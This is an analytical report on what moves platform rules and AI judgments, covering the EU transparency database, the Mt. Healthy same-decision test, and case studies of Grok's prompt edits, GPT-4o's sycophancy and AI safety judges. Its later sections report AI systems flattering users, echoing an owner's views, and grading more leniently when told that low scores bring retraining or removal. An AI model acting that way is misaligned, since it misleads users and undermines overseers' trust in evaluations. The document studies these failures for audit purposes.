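Vague labels may not be entirely the platforms' fault. Ranucci and colleagues compared the database's categories with 447 policy documents from 31 large services and noted that the catch-all category has its own keywords for nudity and age limits, which overlap with more specific categories. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so two platforms could honestly label the same removal differently. The researchers also used an AI model to sort the documents, and it assigned the catch-all more often than any other category. That result is much weaker, because the model's labels agreed poorly with those of the one person who checked a sample.

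The free-text explanations don't make up for this. According to Ranucci and colleagues, an earlier study matched 100 TikTok statements to the most relevant clauses in TikTok's rules and found that both the statements and the clauses were often very broad. Another study found that written terms accounted for only a fraction of one platform's removals. If that is common, comparing removals with dated terms will miss many changes, because moderators are using something other than the written terms.

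*Record Sufficiency* (2026) graded 25 statements from 25 platforms using only their database entries, not the versions the platforms sent to users. Users may therefore receive better explanations than the public does.

The dates need checking too. Shahi and colleagues found more than 12,000 TikTok statements from a single day that dated the moderation before the content's publication. These were only about 0.1 percent of TikTok's statements that day, but a search for unusual dates would pick them up. X reported that it had always acted on the day of publication, so its entries never show action against an older post and can't be used to check whether it applied new rules only to later posts. X also reported that 99 percent of its recent decisions were made without automation. This is hard to believe, because almost all of those decisions concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which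 people can't easily find by hand at that scale.

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, are more hopeful. They think the database may allow more people to take part in overseeing platforms, despite inconsistent reporting and a lack of information on language. They studied 439 million statements from eight platforms and found large differences in moderation, with TikTok, YouTube and X standing out most, and that automation was associated with faster decisions. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, judged the database against its legal objectives, which include letting outsiders scrutinize moderation decisions, and concluded that it falls short.

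### Enforcement up to 2026

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its lack of transparency, according to Shahi and colleagues. In 2024 it opened proceedings against Facebook and Instagram over alleged failures to reduce threats to civic discourse and elections. Opening proceedings doesn't establish a breach. The case against X had no visible effect on the platform's entries in the database, which were as implausible in October 2024 as in the first months.

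The Commission also tried to improve the reporting format by requiring platforms to use common templates for their periodic transparency reports from July 2025, and it adjusted the database to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the new reports and all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in the following six months. Every platform still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness, and some gave information in their reports that contradicted their database entries. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, so even removals per user would be unreliable there.

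By then, Trujillo and colleagues write, several of the Commission's proceedings against major platforms involved alleged transparency failures.

### Is the Act itself pressure?

US officials and the House Judiciary Committee object that the Act puts regulatory pressure on speech. In one sense it does, because companies fear its penalties, as they would fear the penalties of any enforceable law.

The objection is strongest where the Act's demands are vague. A company that has to reduce "threats to civic discourse" can't easily tell how much lawful political speech it may leave up, and removing more of it may look safer than arguing with a regulator. Americans also object that companies may apply rules written for Europe to everyone, in which case American users are affected by a law made by legislators they couldn't vote for.

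The Commission can answer that nothing in the text of Articles 14, 17 and 24(5) of the Act requires a platform to ban a lawful opinion. The articles let the company write its own terms, but require it to respect freedom of expression when enforcing them and to give users reasons and a way to appeal. This is a good defense of those three articles, and people who worry about censorship ought to like most of what they contain. It is a weaker defense of the duties concerning elections and civic discourse, because there a company may choose the wording of its rule but has to satisfy the Commission that it has done enough.

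A published law still differs from a private demand in ways that matter to an auditor. Anyone can read the Act, it sets the same duties for competing platforms of the same size, and a company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. In 2021, by contrast, Facebook's users didn't know about the "tense conversations" that its staff blamed for its rule on the origin of COVID-19, so they couldn't contest them.

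A law also gives a company a reason that others can check. If a platform says it banned threats because a law required it, an outsider can read the law. If the platform banned insults at the same time and the law doesn't cover them, the ban on insults needs another explanation.

But officials can use a published law to make private demands. Suppose a regulator who is investigating a platform phones its policy chief and says that a certain topic worries him. The investigation is lawful and the Act is public, but the call is not a ruling, and the platform can't easily appeal it. The Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books* used its lists of books in much the same way.

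The Transparency Database would probably not reveal such a call. Platforms must count formal orders from EU governments in their periodic reports, but the database has no specific field for an informal request from an official. A platform can enter one as "other type of notification", and naming the source is optional. If the official persuades the platform to change the rule itself, even an honest company will record the later removals as made on its own initiative under its own terms. The Act would have to make companies explain significant rule changes and disclose which officials had asked for them to reveal this kind of influence.

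## Testing whether pressure or evidence caused a change

Even if companies had to disclose every call from an official, outsiders would still need to work out whether a call made a difference. US courts face a similar problem when a public employer has two reasons for getting rid of someone and the Constitution forbids one of them. Their test comes from a dispute over a schoolteacher in Ohio.

### The teacher who phoned a radio station

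Fred Doyle began teaching in the Mt. Healthy school district in 1966 and later led the local teachers' association for a year. From early 1970 he got into a series of quarrels. A colleague slapped him during an argument, and Doyle demanded a punishment so persistently that the school suspended both of them for a day. He argued with cafeteria staff about how much spaghetti they had served him, called students "sons of bitches", and made an obscene gesture at two girls who ignored his orders. In February 1971 his principal circulated a memo on teachers' dress. Doyle passed its contents to a disc jockey, who announced the dress code as news.

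About a month later the superintendent recommended not rehiring Doyle, and the school board agreed. When Doyle asked why, the superintendent cited a "notable lack of tact" and gave two examples, the radio call and the obscene gesture.

In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*, a school board had dropped a teacher who made obscene gestures at children and called a radio station. The board was free to drop Doyle for the gestures, but a trial judge held that the First Amendment protected the call and ordered the board to take him back because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision. Rehnquist (1977), writing for the Supreme Court, held that this was not enough to justify the order. The teacher must first prove that the Constitution protected his conduct and that the conduct was a "motivating factor" in the decision. If he does, the board must prove that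 it would probably have made the same decision without that conduct.

Rehnquist worried that the trial judge's rule could leave a teacher better off for having made the call. A weak candidate for renewal could do something controversial, and the board could then hardly avoid thinking about it when it turned him down. Rehnquist thought the Constitution required only that the call leave Doyle no worse off.

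The board has to show that it would have dropped Doyle anyway. This is much harder than showing that it had the power to, since Doyle had no tenure and the board could have dropped him for no reason at all. Lawyers call this second step the same-decision defense, and MTSU's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* describes it as the reason the case remains significant. The justices sent Doyle's case back to the lower courts, and the board eventually won.

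Making the board prove the second step is sensible because its members know what else they were considering and hold the records. The first step, though, can favor less candid officials. The trial judge thought the superintendent's letter made the call's role clear, so a superintendent who mentioned only the gesture would have been harder to catch.

### Two questions about a rule change

The same-decision defense deals only with the forbidden reason. To judge a rule change, an investigator needs to ask whether it would have happened without the pressure and also whether it would have happened without the evidence.

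Suppose a video site has always allowed lock-picking lessons. In May, a lock manufacturer threatens to withdraw its advertising unless the site bans the lessons. That month, researchers also publish a study finding that burglars learn from such lessons. The site bans them in June.

| Without the threat | Without the study | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No ban | The site responded to the study, and the threat made no difference |
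| No ban | Ban | The site gave in to the threat, and if it cites the study, that is a pretext |
| No ban | No ban | It took both, for example because executives read the study only once they stood to lose money |
| Ban | Ban | Either would have been enough, or the site would have banned the lessons anyway |

If a court applied the same-decision defense to the site, the ban would survive in the first and last rows. That seems a little harsh on a site that needed both the research and the threat to act, since companies often ignore good research and a threat may finally get them to read it. But a site that reads research only when an advertiser insists will miss research that advertisers don't care about.

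The last row is the hard one. An investigator can start by asking whether the site would have banned the lessons if neither the threat nor the study had existed. If so, perhaps because a new chief executive disliked the lessons, neither mattered. If not, each was sufficient by itself, and the usual test for a cause fails. The ban would have happened without the threat, so by that test the threat didn't cause it. The same reasoning rules out the study, which wrongly leaves the ban with no cause.

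Rehnquist's reasoning would let this ban stand, since the site's users are no worse off than they would have been without the threat. That is a reasonable way to treat the ban, but it doesn't show that the site can be trusted, because the site would have banned the lessons even if researchers had found them harmless. If the researchers later retract their study, a site that acted only on evidence would lift the ban, but this one may keep it because of the manufacturer's threat.

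Doyle could only keep or lose his job, but a site can choose when to act, how widely and how harshly. The study alone might have led to a warning label in September, and the threat might have led the site to impose a ban in June instead. In that case the investigator has to ask the two questions about each part of the change. Facebook's step from demoting the laboratory-origin claim to removing it is a real example.

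### Does it matter where a rule came from?

One can object that it doesn't matter what caused the change. If lock-picking lessons help burglars, banning them is a good rule even if someone was threatened into adopting it. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without looking at the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy.

This is correct as a point about the rule. But Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, imagines a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty, but ignores them and believes it because a coin landed heads. Her verdict is true and her evidence supports it, yet we would not want her on another jury. A site that has a sound study but ignores it and acts on a threat is in much the same position.

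Learning where a judgment came from often shouldn't make anyone doubt it. White (2010) gives an example in *You just believe that because*. He believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory both explains and justifies his belief.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a more troubling case in a lecture from the Gifford Archives. He recalled growing up in a "culture of conviction", with communist hymns, and wondered how people keep the beliefs they were raised with once they know that their upbringing is the cause. He noticed the same thing in his academic views. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school essentially on a whim. He later realized that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth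 depends on the world. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.

If this makes Cohen's belief irrational, a great many religious and political beliefs are irrational too. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot thinks Cohen's argument for this conclusion is fallacious. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin saw no problem, because someone with good reasons for a belief can consider himself lucky that his upbringing led him to it.

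Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) shows what is wrong with Dworkin's reply. In the paper's example, you watch a short video as part of an experiment and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. You find the data overwhelming and buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't answer that pet therapy clearly works and that you must therefore have seen the video without cues, because someone who had seen the cues would say the same.

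Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason can't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. By this standard, Cohen should worry if he thought Harvard was just as good a place to learn philosophy. He needn't worry if he knew, for example, that Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction was so charismatic that students believed anything he told them, while his Oxford counterpart was dull.

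She does not require people to prove their own reliability before they believe anything. White had warned that this requirement leads to general skepticism, because people may have nothing left to prove their reliability with. So the mere possibility of bad influence isn't enough reason for doubt. Every commercial site has advertisers who might leave, and that alone is no reason to distrust its rules.

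In the lock-picking case, the executives who received the threat had a financial motive to find the study convincing, like the people in the experiment, and rereading it won't remove that motive. A user who never saw the study, but assumed the lessons were dangerous because the site had banned them, should also become less confident once she learns of the threat. But the manufacturer's threat isn't evidence that the lessons are safe, either. A criminologist with no stake who checked the study herself has no reason to change her mind. Other people don't need to lose confidence either if the site had already decided on the evidence and the threat only made it act sooner.

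Agreement between platforms can't replace the criminologist, because five platforms that all fear the same regulator may well adopt the same rule. According to Vavova, White thinks that cases like Cohen's are really about disagreement, and that Cohen should be bothered that able philosophers at Harvard think otherwise. She answers that a bias would still be a problem if everyone shared it and nobody disagreed.

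The argument is weaker when a standard is vague. Two sensible people can read the same study and disagree about whether lock-picking lessons are "harmful" enough to ban. If either answer is reasonable, the site's choice isn't necessarily wrong just because a threat decided it. Vavova replies to a similar point that an influence can still make people violate their own standards. Valve's departure from its own policy on legal games is an example.

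### Protests that carry information

Pressure is harder to separate from evidence when the same people supply both. Suppose two thousand burglary victims threaten to cancel their subscriptions to the video site, and many of them describe how the burglar got in. Their accounts are evidence about the lessons, while their threat is pressure. An investigator should remove only the threat, by asking whether the site would have banned the lessons if it had heard the same accounts from people with no subscriptions to cancel.

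The number of complaints is informative for some rules and not for others. A thousand copies of one form letter contain a single argument, so they are much poorer evidence about burglary than two hundred separate accounts. If the rule concerns what people find offensive, the number of offended people is part of what the site needs to know. Even then, the members of an organized campaign are seldom a fair sample of users. A site that listens only to organized groups will get a distorted picture even if all their complaints are accurate, because it never hears from people too poor or too scattered to organize.

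The school board in Ohio also treated Doyle's call as information, seeing it as evidence that he lacked tact. He did apologize to the principal for not raising his criticism with the school first. The trial judge replied that a court may not limit free speech on grounds of tact. Moderators usually have no such rule about which information to ignore.

### Signs of pressure when motives are hidden

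Timing is the easiest sign to check, but it is also easy to overinterpret. The superintendent recommended against rehiring Doyle a month after the radio call, but he made rehiring recommendations every year, so the gap mostly reflects the school calendar. A change on an unscheduled date is more suspicious, though the same crisis may produce both evidence and pressure in the same week.

Internal records are better evidence, especially if they predate the pressure. An April draft of the lock-picking ban would show that the site was considering it before the manufacturer's threat in May, but not that the site would have adopted it without the threat, since companies abandon many drafts. Records written after a decision are less reliable because the people writing them may want to excuse themselves, as Facebook's staff may have done in the released emails. Written records may also be incomplete,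 because executives who expect a subpoena can talk by phone instead.

Comparing the change with what the pressuring party wanted can also help. If the manufacturer objected only to lock-picking lessons but the site also banned videos about burglar alarms, the manufacturer's demand doesn't explain the second ban. The site may have acted from conviction, or it may have been frightened and gone further than it had to. Itch.io, for instance, hid far more games than the campaign had targeted because it was in a hurry. A change that falls short of the demand is just as ambiguous, since it may reflect independent judgment or a successful negotiation.

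Similar cases without the pressure are useful where they exist. The superintendent in Ohio recommended against rehiring nine other teachers that year, which suggests that the board would drop a teacher even without a call to a radio station. But the opinion doesn't describe what the nine had done. A teacher who had made the same gesture as Doyle but hadn't called the station would be a far better comparison. The fact that the board kept Doyle until he made the call doesn't show that the call was why it dropped him, because his contract ran from 1969 to 1971 and the board had not had to decide on a renewal since the quarrels began. For the lock-picking ban, an investigator could look at a rival site that knew about the study and received no threat, although the rival may have feared that it would be threatened too.

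A departure from normal practice can also suggest that pressure caused a change. Rehnquist noted that the board did not claim Doyle had violated any established policy, and that its response to the call seemed ad hoc. Meta's hurried revision of its hateful conduct rules raises the same suspicion. But organizations also skip steps in real emergencies, or because the person in charge is impatient.

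Sometimes an investigator can wait until the pressure has gone. Rehnquist supported his test by citing an earlier ruling that allowed prosecutors to use a second confession, made 12 hours after an involuntary one, if the effects of the coercion had worn off enough. Similarly, if the lock manufacturer goes bankrupt and the site's executives review the ban and keep it, they probably think it has some merit. If they never review the ban, its survival is much weaker evidence of that, because leaving a rule alone takes no effort and spares them from admitting that they gave in.

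Several weak signs can add up to a strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent. A sign favors pressure to the extent that it is more likely when pressure caused the change than when evidence did. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds and thinks a ban within a month of the threat is twice as likely if the site gave in. The odds of pressure are then 2 to 1. If a skipped consultation is also twice as likely under pressure, multiplying gives 4 to 1, or 80 percent. But a site in a hurry for any reason will act quickly and skip the consultation, so the investigator has counted much the same fact twice, and the real odds may be little better than 2 to 1.

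## AI judgments moved by an owner, by users' approval and by stated consequences

An investigator can sometimes test what influenced an AI model's judgment by asking the same question again with one suspected cause removed. This comes close to rerunning the event without that cause, which nobody can do for the manufacturer's threat to the lock-picking site in June. In 2025 reporters used this method on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

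Grok answers users publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes people asking it to referee their arguments, so its answers serve as verdicts.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

A system prompt, the closest thing Grok has to a written rule, is text that a company puts in front of every conversation with its model. The model processes it together with the user's question, and users normally don't see it. It can set a tone, forbid a topic or name sources to distrust. The company can edit it without retraining the model, so a new version can affect the next answer.

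At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI edited Grok's prompt, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the edit unauthorized and a violation of its internal policies in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit got around the company's review process. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that a co-founder blamed a former OpenAI employee for the February incident.

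After the May edit, xAI promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can compare dated versions. Meta's users have no such record of the private guidance that its moderators follow.

Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI published instructions telling Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to mention this to users. Another instruction called for "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Within days, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

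xAI apologized and blamed a different change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports its explanation that an update to other code, at about 11 pm on 7 July, had brought back a set of discarded instructions for 16 hours. If so, people who studied the current prompt on GitHub were probably reading the wrong text.

But the faulty update can't explain an exchange from the weekend before it, quoted in MS NOW's opinion piece *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. Grok said that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and linked this to "progressive ideologies" in films. NBC News found an earlier answer on the same topic in which Grok had criticized "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control. The instructions published that weekend are a more likely cause of the shift, but Grok's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so a single pair of answers is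 weak evidence.

### The same questions under old instructions

The New York Times ran a better test. According to The Decoder, Times reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API. They attached system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, so the test replayed the same questions under old and new rules. WBUR (2025) mentions thousands of answers, so the reporters evidently asked each question many times, which helps distinguish a real shift from random variation between runs.

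By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June it told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

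The Times also tried a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, which is good evidence that the instructions caused most of the slant. The leftward shifts are harder to explain, because nobody at xAI is known to have asked for them and they went against what Musk wanted. An instruction like "be politically incorrect" is so vague that even the person who approves it can't predict all the verdicts it will change.

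### Does ownership make an edit legitimate?

The July instructions did well on some of the criteria that the May edit failed. Musk controlled xAI and had publicly promised changes, so there is little reason to doubt the company's authority to make them. The instructions were public and dated, and they affected only new answers.

Musk's stated reason was weaker. Some news reports are biased, and a chatbot shouldn't simply repeat them. But that was a reason to check the studies behind Grok's answer about violence, and telling Grok to distrust the media doesn't check them. WBUR reports that in another case Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", which matched his own view. He seems to have decided what answer he wanted first, then chosen a rule that would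 produce it.

Nobody had to threaten Musk, who was apparently acting on conviction, although his employees may have felt pressure. The criterion that rules should change because of evidence rather than pressure doesn't obviously cover a rule-maker who does what he already wanted to do, yet his decisions can be just as insensitive to evidence as those made under threat.

Musk had promised "political neutrality", so users who asked Grok to settle an argument had some reason to rely on that. His defenders could reply that every company chooses how its chatbot treats politics, just as a newspaper owner may set an editorial line. That would be a fair defense if Grok had been sold as conservative. Early in 2026 xAI became more open about the slant. In the Fox News article *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, a spokesperson called Grok 4.20 the only "non-woke AI in existence",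 while still promising "evidence-based answers".

An owner can also influence a model without editing anything. In July 2025 xAI admitted that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to match the company's views. Grok did this without needing an instruction to copy Musk, so looking for one would not have revealed the behavior. Willison found the fix in the published prompt, a new line telling Grok that its responses must come from "independent analysis".

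### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

People ask OpenAI's ChatGPT whether a business plan is sound or a decision wise. In April 2025 it began offering uncritical praise for almost any idea and even supporting delusions, VentureBeat (2025) reported. But OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy.

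OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training behind the April update to GPT-4o. The model learns to produce more of whatever OpenAI rates highly, just as models graded by AI overseers learn to produce what those overseers rate highly. OpenAI's rating is a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the signal could also reward agreement, since people tend to like being agreed with.

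For example, suppose a candid review of a bad business plan scores 8 on the older signals and 5 on user approval, while a flattering review scores 6 on the older signals and 9 on approval. If approval gets 10% of the weight, the candid review scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If approval gets 40%, the flattering review scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Over many prompts, the model learns to flatter, although nobody has changed the Model Spec or decided that bad business plans are good.

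OpenAI thinks something similar happened. In what it calls an early assessment, it says that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. Outsiders can't check this, because they would have to retrain the model without the new signal.

None of OpenAI's tests for launch tracked sycophancy. Its standard tests covered mathematics, coding and general conversation, and the results looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. The only sign of trouble came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched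 it anyway because the trial users were happy.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, conceding that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a second, much more damaging account three days later, OpenAI admitted that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not built a launch test for it, and that overruling the testers was "the wrong call". It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes had said too little about the changes.

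OpenAI had the authority to launch the update, but nobody had authorized the flattery. By the definitions used here, the shift was both drift and a corruption of judgment. Thumbs-up ratings are good evidence of what people enjoy reading but very weak evidence of whether a business plan will work.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges grade more leniently when they read what will happen to the model they are judging, as a driving examiner might after learning that a candidate will lose his job if he fails.

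The researchers collected 1,520 AI responses of four kinds: safe answers, ambiguous ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. Three models labeled each response safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. In the baseline condition, the system prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. The other three conditions each added a short notice that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be permanently removed from use, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. Because each model judged the same responses in every condition, differences between responses can't explain a shift in its judgments.

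The effect was clearest in ambiguous responses to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of these responses that each judge called unsafe.

| Judge | No notice | Retraining | Removal | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

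The notice about release to millions of users caused the largest drop, 9.8 percentage points, which means DeepSeek-R1 flagged about 30 percent fewer of these responses. The researchers had expected the notice to make judges stricter, and a careful human judge would probably have reacted that way.

Outside this group the effect is smaller and less regular. In the full results for WildGuard, another safety benchmark, judges became more lenient in 16 comparisons and stricter in 13, and did not change in 7. Gupta and colleagues report that the average shift for each judge and notice over both benchmarks was between 2.2 and 3.5 points towards leniency, but averaging the entries in their detailed results gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. On a third benchmark, which uses ordinary questions, the notices often made judges harsher towards refusals.

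Leniency also reduced one kind of error. Qwen wrongly called 10 percent of the safe HarmBench answers unsafe without a notice, and 7.3 percent with any of the three notices.

The experiment also lacks two controls. The researchers didn't run the baseline twice, so nobody knows how many verdicts would have changed on a second run without the notices. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which had the largest drop and was the only judge with a setting that adds randomness to its answers. The researchers also didn't test a notice that mentioned an audit but no consequence. The notices they used contained more than a consequence, and one, for example, called the evaluation "a critical safety audit". Since opposite consequences pushed the verdicts in the same direction, the judges may have been reacting to any official-sounding notice.

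DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The researchers searched the reasoning in 4,560 judgments for words connected with the notices and reported no matches. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this kind of bias.

That would be an important result, but the search found suspiciously little and may not have worked properly. Its list included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up at least occasionally in their ordinary sense in thousands of passages about dangerous chemicals and other harms. The detailed results also list only 9 to 13 DeepSeek-R1 judgments in some groups that should contain 80. The evidence that notices can soften verdicts on ambiguous material is decent, at least for these three models, but someone needs to read a sample by hand to check whether the reasoning hides this effect.

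### Finding the cause afterwards

Each of these influences needs a different replay. For an edited instruction like Grok's, an investigator can do what the Times did and restore the old prompt. That wouldn't have worked for GPT-4o, because the model itself had changed. The investigator would need the version from before 24 April, which OpenAI had kept.

Comparing an old judge with a new one might miss the influence of a notice about consequences. If both versions read that a low score means removal, both may score the same response leniently, and their agreement will look reassuring. The investigator has to take the notice out and have them score the response again. She may not think to do this because the notice doesn't look like a rule, and none of the notices in the experiment told the judges to be lenient.

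The three cases also differ in who could have prevented them. A second person can review an author's edit to a prompt before it takes effect. No user did anything wrong by pressing thumbs-up on a kind answer, so OpenAI could only have caught the problem by testing the trained model for flattery. A notice about consequences may come from a well-meaning engineer who thinks the AI judge should be given information about how important its work is.

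Much of what a model reads before answering may not come from its developer. In a study reported in October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 US election races. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 percent of Grok's answers. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to answer the same direct question.

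When the researchers switched off internet search for a sample of 30 races, Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose the Democrat in 24. The sample is small, but it suggests that Grok's preference depended heavily on what it searched for and found. A change to a voter guide could therefore change Grok's recommendation, even if xAI left the model and the prompt alone.

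UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that the researchers couldn't isolate this completely because they could neither read nor remove about 1,240 extra tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in every request to Grok.

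## Human and AI graders whose verdicts moved while the written standard stayed the same

xAI edited Grok's prompt and OpenAI changed what it rewarded in ChatGPT, so in both cases an investigator had a change to look for. Graders can also shift their verdicts when nobody has touched the instructions. This happens to people who mark exams, and the usual way of catching it works on AI models too, with some complications.

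### Re-marking old exam scripts

Suppose two hundred teachers spend three weeks marking history essays using the same marking guide. By the third week, some have become more generous because a passable essay looks good after hundreds of weak ones, while others have become stricter because they are sick of seeing the same mistake. Exam researchers call this rater drift.

Average marks alone can't show whether markers have drifted, because later candidates may have written better essays. An exam board can check by mixing old essays, with their original marks hidden, in with the new ones. Suppose last year's essays averaged 6.1 and this year's average 6.8. The board takes 200 of last year's essays, which also averaged 6.1 at the time, and this year's markers give them an average of 6.6. Of the 0.7-point rise, 0.5 then came from more lenient marking and 0.2 from better essays.

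The subtraction works only if markers don't recognize the old essays and have become equally generous towards old and new ones. It also needs enough old essays per marker to average out ordinary inconsistency, so correcting a marker's other grades from a single old essay would be unreliable.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used this method on researchers. They asked 63 scientists at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own fields from 0 to 10, then to rate a second set of seven, typically about three weeks later. Six of the ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh, based on a recent paper by other scientists, was the same both times, and participants were not told beforehand that an idea would return.

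Between the rounds, the team adjusted the AI system's own scoring to match the first-round ratings and used it to choose the second set of ideas from the same pool. The new set scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea also went up, by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each scientist's change on that idea, the gain became a loss of about 0.16 points, so the higher raw scores don't show that the system had learned what the scientists liked.

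This is a useful warning for anyone who tunes an AI system to human ratings and then asks the same people whether it improved, but it is weaker evidence of drift than the paper's title suggests. The 0.44-point rise could well be chance (*p* = 0.12), and individual ratings were so inconsistent that one scientist's score had to move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that her view had changed. The corrected result no longer shows a clear gain, but it doesn't rule one out, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45. Ideas may also look better on a second reading because they are familiar. That would make the correction too large, since about half of the AI ideas in the second round were new to the scientists.

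A grader can become more generous without changing her mind about what makes an idea good. The scientists' priorities looked steadier than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much originality, clarity and six other qualities counted towards the overall rating.

### How often an AI judge disagrees with itself

Developers who want repeatable verdicts usually fix the version of the AI judge and set its "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much verdicts still vary between runs under these settings. Four AI judges compared answers from ten models with a standard answer to the same question, and picked the better one or called a tie. Each judge made every comparison ten times.

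On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions, two runs disagreed in 4.94 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.16 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet reached 9.71 percent on another set of questions. So an auditor can't assume that one model's noise level holds for another model, or even for the same model on a different task.

The noise was concentrated in a few comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5 percent of comparisons. In the rest, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Much of this noise averages out over hundreds of questions, and Gemini ranked the same five models at the top in every run. Sonnet 4.5 did not, and its top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

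Ayyagari also compared Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, Sonnet 4.6. The two versions ranked about five of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Two runs of the same version differed on about two pairs on average and about seven at worst, so someone who ran each version once could easily have mistaken noise for a change in judgment, or the reverse.

The likely cause is that cloud services process many requests together, which can slightly alter the arithmetic, but Ayyagari didn't test this. All four judges ran on one Google platform, so the figures may differ on other platforms.

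### A judge that got worse partway through a study

An AI grader's tools can change even when its model stays the same. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied why language models invent references. Automatic searches of scholarly and legal databases had failed to confirm 31,980 citations, so an AI judge with web access looked them up. During the study, the judge became worse at finding evidence and began failing to confirm works that existed, which pushed its verdicts towards "fabricated". Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits.

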